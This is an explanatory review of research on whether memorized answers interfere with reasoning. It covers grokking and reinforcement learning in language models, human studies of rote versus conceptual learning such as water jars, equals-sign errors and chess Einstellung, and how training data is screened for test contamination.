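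Researchers can delete an answer from the database in Zhao and colleagues' networks and be fairly sure that the network can't recall it. They could then apply the same reinforcement learning to two copies of a network, one with the answers in its database and one without, and test both on new problems to see whether recalling answers had kept the first copy from learning to derive them. The existing database holds facts such as dates and birthplaces, so researchers would first have to add mathematics problems and their solutions.

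## Whether memorizing gives way to general rules

Some small networks memorize at first and later replace the memorized answers with a general rule. If large language models do the same, memorized answers might delay reasoning without permanently crowding it out.

### Accuracy that arrives late

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered this late change in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where counting starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. They used 97 numbers instead of 12, trained a small network on half of all the possible division problems, and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

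The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. On the half of the problems held out from training, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this grokking.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. Accuracy on training and test problems rises at about the same time when there are plenty of examples, but the delay grows quickly as examples become scarce. For one operation, when the network was training on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. The network never learned a general rule for some operations, including x³ + xy² + y, where it only memorized examples even with 95% of the table.

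### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned. Theirs added numbers on a clock of 113, after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It used this procedure:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes 2πka ÷ 113.
2. Combine the angles for a and b, using standard trigonometric identities, into the angle for a + b.
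3. Score every possible answer c with cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. Add up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

The sum wraps around at 113 automatically, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.71. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

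To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, however, that networks trained with different settings learn different mechanisms for the same task.

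Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues track it during training. The network memorized the examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then built the rule over the next 8,000 while its test accuracy barely moved. Accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized part shrank. So the rule developed gradually and was largely working before the network's test answers reflected it. Memorization clearly interfered with the rule here, and the interference ended only because training continued long after the network had fitted its examples.

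### Why a rule can replace a table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by what each solution costs. Developers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network answers every training problem correctly, it can still lower the total by giving the same answers, just as confidently, with smaller weights. A memorized table needs more weight for each example it stores, while the weight a rule needs stays about the same.

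Suppose that storing each example takes 1 unit of weight and the rule takes 1,000. (Weights in real networks don't add up this neatly.) With 300 training examples, a table of stored examples takes 300 units, less than the rule. With 5,000 examples, the table takes 5,000, and weight decay gradually moves the network to the rule. The two take equal weight at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. The network memorizes first because a table is quicker to learn. In their simulation, when the network could learn both equally fast, it generalized without delay.

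One test of the idea used addition with 113 numbers. Some networks were trained on random answers, so they could only memorize. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The estimated critical size was somewhat below 1,500 examples, or about 12% of the addition table.

If the network that learned the rule from 5,000 examples is then trained on only 300 of them, the rule still answers all 300 correctly, but a memorized table could now do so with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would go back to memorizing, and it did. Its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 100% to nearly zero when the smaller set was below a critical size. They call this ungrokking. As they had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. Near the critical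 size, accuracy stopped falling partway in a few of their 200 runs, including one that settled at 83%.

This is good evidence for the theory, because nobody had reported ungrokking before. But the theory is incomplete, because the best-known example of grokking, the division network that took a million steps, was trained without weight decay. Something else must also be able to lead a network to the rule, and Varma and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm itself exerts a similar pressure.

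The delay also depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They trace grokking to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the size of the weights.

### Grammar in early pretraining

Pretraining is different because a network usually sees most passages only a few times and learns thousands of skills at once. Varma and colleagues point out that their sharp switch from memorizing to general rules requires two distinct solutions with nothing in between, whereas a language model probably has many solutions that are partly general.

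*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters generalized long after it memorized. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 study fine-tuned the model before testing it, so pretraining may not explain the delay. They also object that the study judged memorization from training loss alone.

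They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they tested which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They then searched the training text for the phrases that distinguish the two sentences, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word.

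The 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the other pairs. This delay appeared for five kinds of grammar, including subject-verb agreement. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced delays this long.

The main analysis covers only five of the 67 sets of sentence pairs. Six met the conditions for the test, but Muckatira and colleagues dropped one because it showed no delay. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which would make them easier with or without memorization, and a random split doesn't control for that. Even for the unexposed pairs, the models had been trained on plenty of other sentences that follow the same rule.

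The delay was also far shorter than in the division network, which needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalize as to memorize. There is no sign that the models discarded the familiar phrases once they had learned the grammar. The study suggests that models do well on familiar wording first and extend the pattern soon afterwards, so early reliance on memorized phrases needn't be permanent.

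### Logic puzzles, memorized and solved

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says, "We are both knaves." Bob can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight. If Bob instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then he is the knight and Ann is the knave. A model that repeats its memorized answer to the first puzzle will get the second one wrong.

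Xie and colleagues used such changes to measure memorization:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after a small change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.36. An unreliable reasoner would also score above zero, since it would fail some of the changed puzzles by accident. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is more telling than a score above zero.

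Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini memorized heavily, with memorization scores of around 50% on training puzzles with eight people. But they also got better at new puzzles as they memorized more. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually helped them solve puzzles with other numbers. As training went on, Llama failed a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved when those puzzles were changed. Its memorization score still went up, which was possible because it was solving more puzzles overall.

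The models learned to solve new puzzles even without seeing any reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers. It then solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. An eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing can't explain this. Llama improved somewhat even when every training answer had at least one mistake, perhaps because the rest of each answer was right. GPT-4o mini did not improve when trained on such answers.

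When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the trained models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. They suggest that the models still associate knights with honesty, which would be interference from pretraining.

These results count against the idea that memorizing a problem stops a model from learning how to solve it. Memory and skill grew together and neither replaced the other, so this isn't grokking. The training, however, was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with no reward.

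### Imitation, reward and changed rules

A well-known comparison suggests that reinforcement learning is better than SFT at producing general rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was then tested on using "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

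The table gives the percentage of card games solved, or of correct navigation steps, under the changed rule.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse after SFT is more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning, which were only about 3 points in the card game. Both methods started from a model that had already been through some SFT, and Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed this to get answers in a stable format. Their reinforcement learning setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker, which RLVR usually doesn't.

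Later work attributes much of the problem to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces the memorization largely to prompts that never varied. If kings count as 10 in every training example, a model can ignore the sentence stating that rule. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on that paper's decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise finds that SFT can generalize as well as reinforcement learning if it has enough data from a suitable source. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that handle images, but proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

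The order of training may matter too. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some studies found SFT made later reinforcement learning less effective, while others found that stopping SFT early gave a better starting point. So Chu and colleagues' title is too general. Their experiment does show that narrow imitation can make a model apply an old rule when the prompt states a new one, and that reinforcement learning on the same narrow task did not have this effect.

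### A sudden rise in reward

*RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (September 2025), reported what looked like grokking during reinforcement learning. Its main task came from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept a robot only if its tape contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

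Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO therefore had nothing to work with. Sun and colleagues got around this in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This partial credit gave the model something to improve, though it still almost never wrote a fully correct program.
2. They then switched to the usual all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the rate shot up to nearly 100%.

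The model eventually solved the whole family, a clear exception to the view that reinforcement learning only selects solutions the base model can already reach within a few hundred attempts. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same sudden rise.

But this jump differs from the one Power and colleagues saw. Their network already answered its training problems correctly, and its accuracy on problems outside the training set rose later. Sun and colleagues' curves show success on the training puzzles themselves, which was close to zero before the jump, so the model had no memorized solutions for a rule to replace. It found a method that worked, and the reward then made it use that method more often.

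GRPO should produce a sudden rise when success starts out rare. Each step used 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 puzzles), so if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a success turns up only about once in 13 steps. If a single strategy solves the puzzles and the model uses it with probability p, GRPO raises the strategy's log-odds at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is tiny when p is tiny. By this formula, a model that goes from 0.01% to 50% spends about 90% of that time below 1%. The curve therefore looks flat and then steep, even though the same process is at work throughout.

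The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. For the main family, practice on related pattern-matching puzzles could replace the warm-up, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colors as numbers could not.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with a different task, writing programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 easy problems of six kinds, such as a rotating container or added gravity. Training success again rose suddenly around step 200.

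| New problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Unusual paths that repeat exactly | almost none |

The model had learned more than the answers to its training problems. It could combine skills it had practiced separately, which it could almost never do before training. Sun and colleagues think this works well in programming because a program can join two pieces of code without a new idea. Training didn't help with problems that needed a new idea, such as the repeating paths.

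### When reward training could cause such a switch

For RLVR to replace memorized answers with a general rule, as training with weight decay replaced the memorized table, three conditions must hold. There must be a rule to learn, as there is for a mathematics problem but not for the name of a capital city. The training set must be large enough that the rule is more efficient than storing the answers. And training must keep favoring the more efficient solution after the model starts getting the answers right.

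Ordinary RLVR falls short mainly on the last condition. In Power's and Nanda's experiments, the prediction error kept changing the network after it had reached full accuracy, because more confident answers still lowered the loss. GRPO stops changing the network once every attempt succeeds, even if the model is only recalling the answer. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) cites evidence that the disappearance of this training signal strongly predicts stalled training.

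Weight decay could continue without a reward signal, but at the usual settings it would do almost nothing. In the common form that Nanda and colleagues used, each step shrinks a weight by the learning rate times the decay setting. With their learning rate of 0.001 and decay setting of 1, 1,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by about 63%. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is at the low end of the range Verma recommends for RLVR. Even with Nanda's strong decay setting, 1,000 steps would then shrink the weight by only 0.05%. Such slow decay also makes ungrokking by weight decay unlikely, although RLVR often uses small sets of problems.

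Developers rarely train long enough to see whether memorizing gives way to general rules. Verma advises stopping when accuracy levels off, because further training "mostly buys noise". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a run that continued past that point, training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that code is correct. The average reward on new problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training, when the reward on training problems was 0.752. This is ordinary overfitting, though a single run can't rule out a later recovery.

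Answers memorized in pretraining may be even harder to replace. Nanda's network learned its table and its rule for the same task, under the same penalty. A language model starts reinforcement learning with the answers already stored, possibly in weights it also uses for other things, so dropping them might reduce any such penalty only slightly.

RLVR can still move a model from recall to derivation without weight decay or a million steps, but it requires training problems that the model can't answer from memory and can sometimes solve by derivation.

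## What research on rote and conceptual learning in people shows

Pupils can also either recall a right answer or work it out, and psychologists and education researchers have studied for decades how memorization and reasoning affect each other. People learn very differently from neural networks, but experiments on people can separate things that are hard to separate in a language model, such as how much a learner knows and how narrowly they have practiced.

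### Remembering, procedures and concepts

Mayer (2002), in *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning*, imagines students who read a textbook chapter on electrical circuits. A student who learned it by rote remembers the terms and facts but can't use them on a new problem, while one who learned it meaningfully can do both. A retention test might involve giving the formula for Ohm's law, and a transfer test might involve explaining how to rearrange a circuit so that more current flows.

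*Developing conceptual understanding and procedural skill in mathematics* (Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali, 2001) draws a different distinction, between procedural knowledge, which is the ability to carry out the steps that solve a problem, and conceptual knowledge, which is an understanding of a subject's ideas and how they relate. For example, a pupil may know the procedure of multiplying length by width to find a rectangle's area. If the pupil also understands that the product counts the unit squares in all the rows, they can work out the area of an L-shaped room.

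If a language model found a rectangle's area by multiplying length by width, that would count as derivation, because the method still works when the numbers change. But a learner can use the method without understanding why it works, and the lack of understanding shows only when the shape changes. According to VanDerHeyden (2024), procedural and conceptual knowledge overlap so much that it is very difficult to measure either by itself.

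### Forty problems of the same kind

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice.

After several problems that could be solved this way, people got one that also had a shortcut. If the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 and the goal is 20, the long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. They then got a problem that only the shortcut could solve, such as measuring 25 with jars of 28, 76 and 3.

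*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that after Luchins's participants had practiced a long method, over 80% of them missed a shortcut when both methods worked. When only the shortcut worked, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practiced the long method.

Luchins said that the number of practice problems made no difference after the first. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to different amounts of practice, and found instead that more practice made performance worse.

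| Practice problems | Used the shortcut on both of the first two problems that allowed it | Solved the problem that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Each group had only about 13 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the trend is clear. The students also got faster with practice. The group given one practice problem spent an average of 32 seconds on it, while the group given 40 spent an average of 18 seconds on the last one.

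Some theories predict that flexibility eventually returns, because once a method becomes automatic, people have more attention to spare for noticing when it doesn't fit. Crooks and McNeil saw no recovery within 40 problems, though they can't rule out a later one.

Luchins tried to prevent the effect, for example by telling people to pay more attention (Binz and Schulz, 2021). In a 1950 passage reproduced by the software company Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and a co-author concede that such measures had mostly failed. More recently, Winter and Ohlsson found in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set* that people's tendency to get stuck was related to how specific their strategy was. So what people learn from the practice problems seems to matter, as well as how many they solve.

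Repetition can even make people less reliable at following a rule they already know. *Modeling Interference Effects In Instructed Category Learning* discusses experiments in which people learned a rule for sorting items and then saw many correctly sorted examples. Although every example had followed the rule, they sometimes broke it afterward, apparently because they were judging new items by their resemblance to remembered ones. This is similar to the interference that memorized knowledge might cause in a language model's reasoning.

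### The equals sign

Children usually practice arithmetic in the form 3 + 4 = __. In 2005, the psychologists Nicole McNeil and Martha Alibali argued that this teaches habits that later get in the way, such as expecting the answer right after the equals sign and adding up every number in sight. *Noticing relevant problem features* (2013) gives a typical problem that exposes them:

3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __

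The correct answer is 9. A child who adds all the numbers writes 15, and a child who adds only the numbers before the equals sign writes 12.

McNeil tested 7- to 11-year-olds in Pittsburgh and Raleigh. The University of Notre Dame's *A mathematical problem that just doesn’t add up* reports that their performance on such problems fell between ages 7 and 9, then rose between 9 and 11. The early decline is consistent with arithmetic practice doing harm. But the older children presumably knew more arithmetic than the 9-year-olds and still did better, so the amount they knew can't fully explain the decline. Canadian children showed a similar pattern, but children in some other countries did not, which suggests that the pattern depends on how children learn arithmetic.

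The habits don't seem to disappear completely. When McNeil and Alibali showed undergraduates equations for only a second and a half, some of them made the same mistakes children make. In the University of Notre Dame's *Arithmetic knowledge hinders algebraic problem solving in undergrads*, McNeil says it would be "silly" for schools to give up arithmetic practice. She suggests varying the format so that children also see __ = 3 + 4.

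### Learning the rule before the reason

Pesek and Kirshner (2000), in *Interference of instrumental instruction in subsequent relational learning*, compared two ways of teaching area and perimeter. One group first learned the rules by rote and then had lessons on what they meant. The other had only the lessons on meaning, and did better. Interviews suggested that the rote lessons had affected how pupils thought about the problems and their attitude towards them.

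Pesek and Kirshner's detailed conclusion is more cautious than their abstract. In a passage quoted in ASCD's *Teach Mathematics Right the First Time*, they write that the first group gained "no more, and most probably less" conceptual understanding. Even gaining no more would be a poor result, because that group had received extra lessons.

*Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports a more closely controlled comparison with eighth-graders in four classes. The first worksheet showed companies that pack clowns into buses, some more tightly than others. Half the pupils learned the formula for density and used it to calculate how crowded each company's buses were. The other half had to invent a single measure of crowding that worked for every company. Three more lessons on density and speed followed the same plan, and the inventing group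 learned the standard formulas only at the end.

The next day, before any further teaching, the pupils redrew the clown worksheet from memory. Weeks later, they had to describe the stiffness of some trampolines, which depends on the ratio of the number of people on the fabric to how far it stretches. Neither group had studied stiffness. Schwartz and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pupils at the same school and a shorter delay. The table gives average scores in percent.

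| Test | Told first (128 pupils in all) | Invented first | Told first (repeat, 120 pupils in all) | Invented first (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface details in the redrawn worksheet | 31.3 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| Ratios in the redrawn worksheet | 52.3 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 58.6 |
| Word problems on density and speed | 75.2 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Using a ratio for the trampolines | 23.0 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 50.9 |

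The two groups did about equally well on ordinary word problems, but the inventing group was more than twice as likely to see that the trampolines also involved a ratio, even though the other group had heard a lecture on the importance of ratios in physics. In the repeat study, weaker students who had invented a measure scored 40.9% on the trampoline problem, compared with 32.9% for stronger students who had been given the formula.

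Remembering the formula didn't help much either. Of the pupils who had learned it first, about a fifth wrote it on their redrawn worksheet, although it wasn't on the original. These pupils reproduced the ratios about as well as the rest of their group. In the talk *Missed in Plain Sight*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues offer a simple explanation: students listen to what the teacher tells them, and "this stops them from seeing what you're talking about".

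The psychologist John Sweller had objected that earlier studies of this kind changed several things at once, so Schwartz and colleagues gave both groups the same worksheets. The inventing group still had about ten more minutes of teaching and spent its time looking for one rule across all the cases, so the benefit may have come from comparing them. Eldridge (2017), in *Inventing a Solution vs. Studying a Worked Solution*, asks whether inventing itself produced the benefit.

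Schwartz and colleagues cite studies in which explaining first helped people learn procedures with many steps, such as database programming, and helped beginners most. In *When instructions don't help* (Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby, 2021), knowing the best strategy in advance helped people sort items by a clear rule, but not when they had to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words.

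The content of the explanation also matters. *Improving conceptual and procedural knowledge* reports a randomized experiment with 180 second-graders. Children given two rounds of teaching on the concept of equality later remembered more, including more about procedures, than children given one round on the concept and one on a procedure.

### Chess players who already have an answer

Experts know far more than pupils who have just learned a formula, so studying them is a better test of whether extensive knowledge makes people rigid. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position and asked for the quickest win. The position had a five-move win by "smothered mate", a pattern every good player knows, and a less familiar win in three moves. All the players soon found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for a shorter win.

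In a second version, one piece stood on a different square, which blocked the familiar win but left the shorter one available. The results come from the researchers' summary, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010). Skill is measured in standard deviations above the average player.

| Players | Skill | Found the shorter win, familiar win available | Found the shorter win, familiar win blocked |
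|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Knowing a good answer made Candidate Masters as unsuccessful as average chess players who had no such distraction. The effect lasted after the familiar win was gone. Experts who had seen the first version took an average of 78 seconds to solve the second, while experts who started with the second took 37 seconds.

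Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked chess players' eye movements to find out why having one solution kept them from finding a better one. The players reported that they were searching for a better solution, but without realizing it, they kept looking at squares that mattered to the one they had already found.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also found that a familiar move drew players' attention, but when that move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. Familiar knowledge therefore did the most harm when it gave an acceptable answer rather than a clearly wrong one.

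The strongest players were the least affected, the opposite of what we would expect if harm simply grew with knowledge. But they may also be more talented, so this doesn't prove that more knowledge protects them.

Bilalić and colleagues also review older claims that expertise makes people rigid, some of which have not held up well. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found that experience with liquids helped. Another found that bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, but still played the changed game better.

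The best evidence that more knowledge can hinder problem solving comes from a 1998 study by the psychologist Jennifer Wiley, in which people had to find a word that linked several others. Some of the problems were designed to suggest a wrong answer from baseball. People who knew more about baseball got stuck more, but only on these problems.

### What stored knowledge adds

The most cited study of how knowledge helps is also about baseball. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, chose 64 seventh- and eighth-graders, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading ability and high or low knowledge of baseball. The pupils read an account of half an inning and then retold it. Good readers recalled an average of 132 of the text's 197 ideas if they knew a lot about baseball and 68 if they knew little. For poor readers, the averages were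 114 and 48.

In *Some context on context* (Seidenberg Reading, 2020), Mark Seidenberg and Molly Farry-Thorn reject the common claim that the study proves knowledge matters more than reading skill. Recht and Leslie had excluded pupils with very weak vocabularies, so the good and poor readers may not have differed much. The groups were also small, and the lack of a statistically reliable difference between them doesn't show that skill is unimportant.

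Reading skill does seem to have helped. Among pupils with similar knowledge of baseball, good readers recalled about 19 more ideas than poor readers. The standard error of this difference is about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although retelling was only one of several tests. Pupils who knew baseball well recalled about 64 more ideas than those who didn't. Sex also complicates this comparison, because most of the pupils who knew baseball were boys and most of the others were girls.

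The finding that knowledge helps people understand and remember a text is much more reliable. Schneider describes soccer studies in which experts with low general aptitude outperformed novices with high aptitude on every test of memory and comprehension. But these studies all tested understanding of a text on a familiar subject and required little reasoning about an unfamiliar one.

In mathematics, learning procedures and learning concepts seem to support each other. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues followed fifth- and sixth-graders learning about decimals. Pupils who began with a better grasp of the concepts improved more at the procedures, and those who improved more at the procedures gained more understanding. These are correlations, so a third factor such as general ability could explain part of them. In a second experiment, helping pupils form a correct picture of the problem made them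 better at the procedures.

Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) taught fourth- and fifth-graders either the concept behind equations like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ or a procedure for solving them. Each kind of lesson improved both conceptual and procedural knowledge, but pupils who learned the concept were better at adapting their procedures to new problems. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015) recount a long dispute over which kind of knowledge should come first.

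Memorized number facts may also help by freeing working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To multiply 47 by 8 mentally, a person can recall that 40 × 8 is 320 and 7 × 8 is 56, then add them. Someone who has to work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition may forget the 320 in the meantime. Crooks and McNeil note that, according to several theories of skill, practice frees working memory by making a task automatic.

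McNeil objects in the University of Notre Dame's *Trouble with algebra?* that arithmetic practice is less straightforwardly beneficial than this suggests. Both views can be right, because the same exercises can make adding 3 + 4 effortless and also teach a child the wrong idea about the equals sign. Practice likewise made people faster but less flexible in the water jar experiment.

### Narrow practice or too much knowledge

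In most of these studies, the harm came from practicing only one kind of thing or from being given an answer before looking for one. How much people knew seems to have mattered less. Schwartz and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence for this, because both groups eventually learned the same formulas and used them about equally well, and only the order and the activity differed.

The water jar experiment is less clear because the amount of practice and its narrowness increased together. Solving 40 problems with the same solution gives a person more experience than solving five, but also a stronger reason to expect that solution again. A better test would compare 40 problems that share a solution with 40 that have different solutions. Wiley's result also shows that knowledge can hurt without recent practice, if a problem suggests the wrong part of it.

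Researchers could test the same idea in language models by keeping the number of memorized problems fixed and varying how the models see them. Models could see each problem in one form or in many, and could see the solutions before attempting similar problems or only afterwards. If the pattern in people carries over, these differences should affect performance on new problems more than doubling the number of memorized problems does.

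### How far the comparison with models goes

A school that graded pupils only on Schwartz and colleagues' word problems would have seen no advantage in the lessons that led to better transfer. RLVR, which rewards final answers, can likewise give full reward to two models that have learned very different things, if its problems never require them to go beyond what is familiar.

After narrow practice on a card game, the model that Chu and colleagues fine-tuned did badly when the card values changed, much like the students who kept using the long method with the water jars.

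The chess players had a reason to keep looking because the researchers had asked for the shortest win, whereas GRPO provides no training signal for further search once all of a model's attempts succeed. The eye-tracking results also resemble the finding that models' written reasoning sometimes only justifies an answer they had already reached. In both cases, the players' or models' accounts of their search were a poor guide to what they were doing. But a player's gaze and a model's confidence are very different measurements, so the resemblance doesn't show a shared mechanism.

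The comparison is weaker for forgetting, which Karpathy thinks pushes people towards general patterns. Schwartz and colleagues found no reliable link in either experiment between forgetting the details of the clown worksheet and remembering its ratios, as there might have been if he were right. Recall of one worksheet after one day is a weak test of his idea, but the results don't support it.

A person doing mental arithmetic can lose track of a number within seconds, while a language model can usually refer back to everything it has written. Memorized sums should therefore save a model less work than they save a child. They may still save some, since DeepSeek's Engram table seemed to free some of a network's early layers for other work.

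People also gain speed by remembering. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1988 theory by the psychologist Gordon Logan, in which a person's memories of past solutions race against the method for working out the answer. Every encounter with a problem adds another memory to the race. Suppose each memory has a 10% chance of coming to mind before the calculation is finished. With n memories, the chance that at least one does is

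chance of recalling first = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that a person remembers the answer before they finish calculating it is 10% after one encounter, 65% after ten and over 99% after fifty. A person can therefore shift from calculating to remembering without any reward for it. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward speed, so it creates no such race between memory and calculation, but a developer who also rewarded short answers would introduce one.

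Seeing answers early may also affect models differently from pupils. A language model sees a great many solutions in pretraining before it attempts any problems for reward, which seems like an extreme case of giving pupils the formula first. But the pupils apparently stopped looking for the pattern once they had a formula to apply, while a network learns from all the text it is given, although it learns little more from a solution it can already predict from memory. In Huang and colleagues' small models, worked solutions helped more when they came early in pretraining, though those models never went through reinforcement learning.

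The biggest difference between these studies and model training is scale. Crooks and McNeil's longest practice session had 40 problems, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read. Web text contains equations in nearly every arrangement, so a model is less likely than a child to learn that the answer always follows the equals sign. It is more likely to pick up narrow habits later, when developers train it for thousands of steps on one kind of problem with one kind of prompt.

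## Which remedies work, and what they cost

Developers can try to keep memorized knowledge from crowding out reasoning by changing the problems, the reward, or the order of training, or by storing facts elsewhere. Most published tests of these remedies measure benchmark scores, which show whether a model improved but not whether it relies less on recall.

### Keeping test problems out of training

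Before training, developers usually search their data for text that overlaps with the tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Amazon did this for a model trained from the open GLM-4.5-Air base. A program picks about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test problem, then discards any training example that contains at least half of any one problem's phrases. This removed 3,529 of about 9 million fine-tuning examples. Amazon ran the same screen on its reinforcement learning problems.

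Mathematics and science tests leak most easily, so they searched for every eight-word phrase from these tests and found 26 matches. They then compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and checked the closest pairs by hand, which turned up another 42. The phrase search had caught only 38% of the 68 matches, although most were AIME 2024 problems copied exactly or with light reformatting. They acknowledge that some leakage may remain.

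*K2-Horizon* (2026) searched all its training data for eight-word overlaps and found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The paper notes that this method can't find paraphrased or translated problems.

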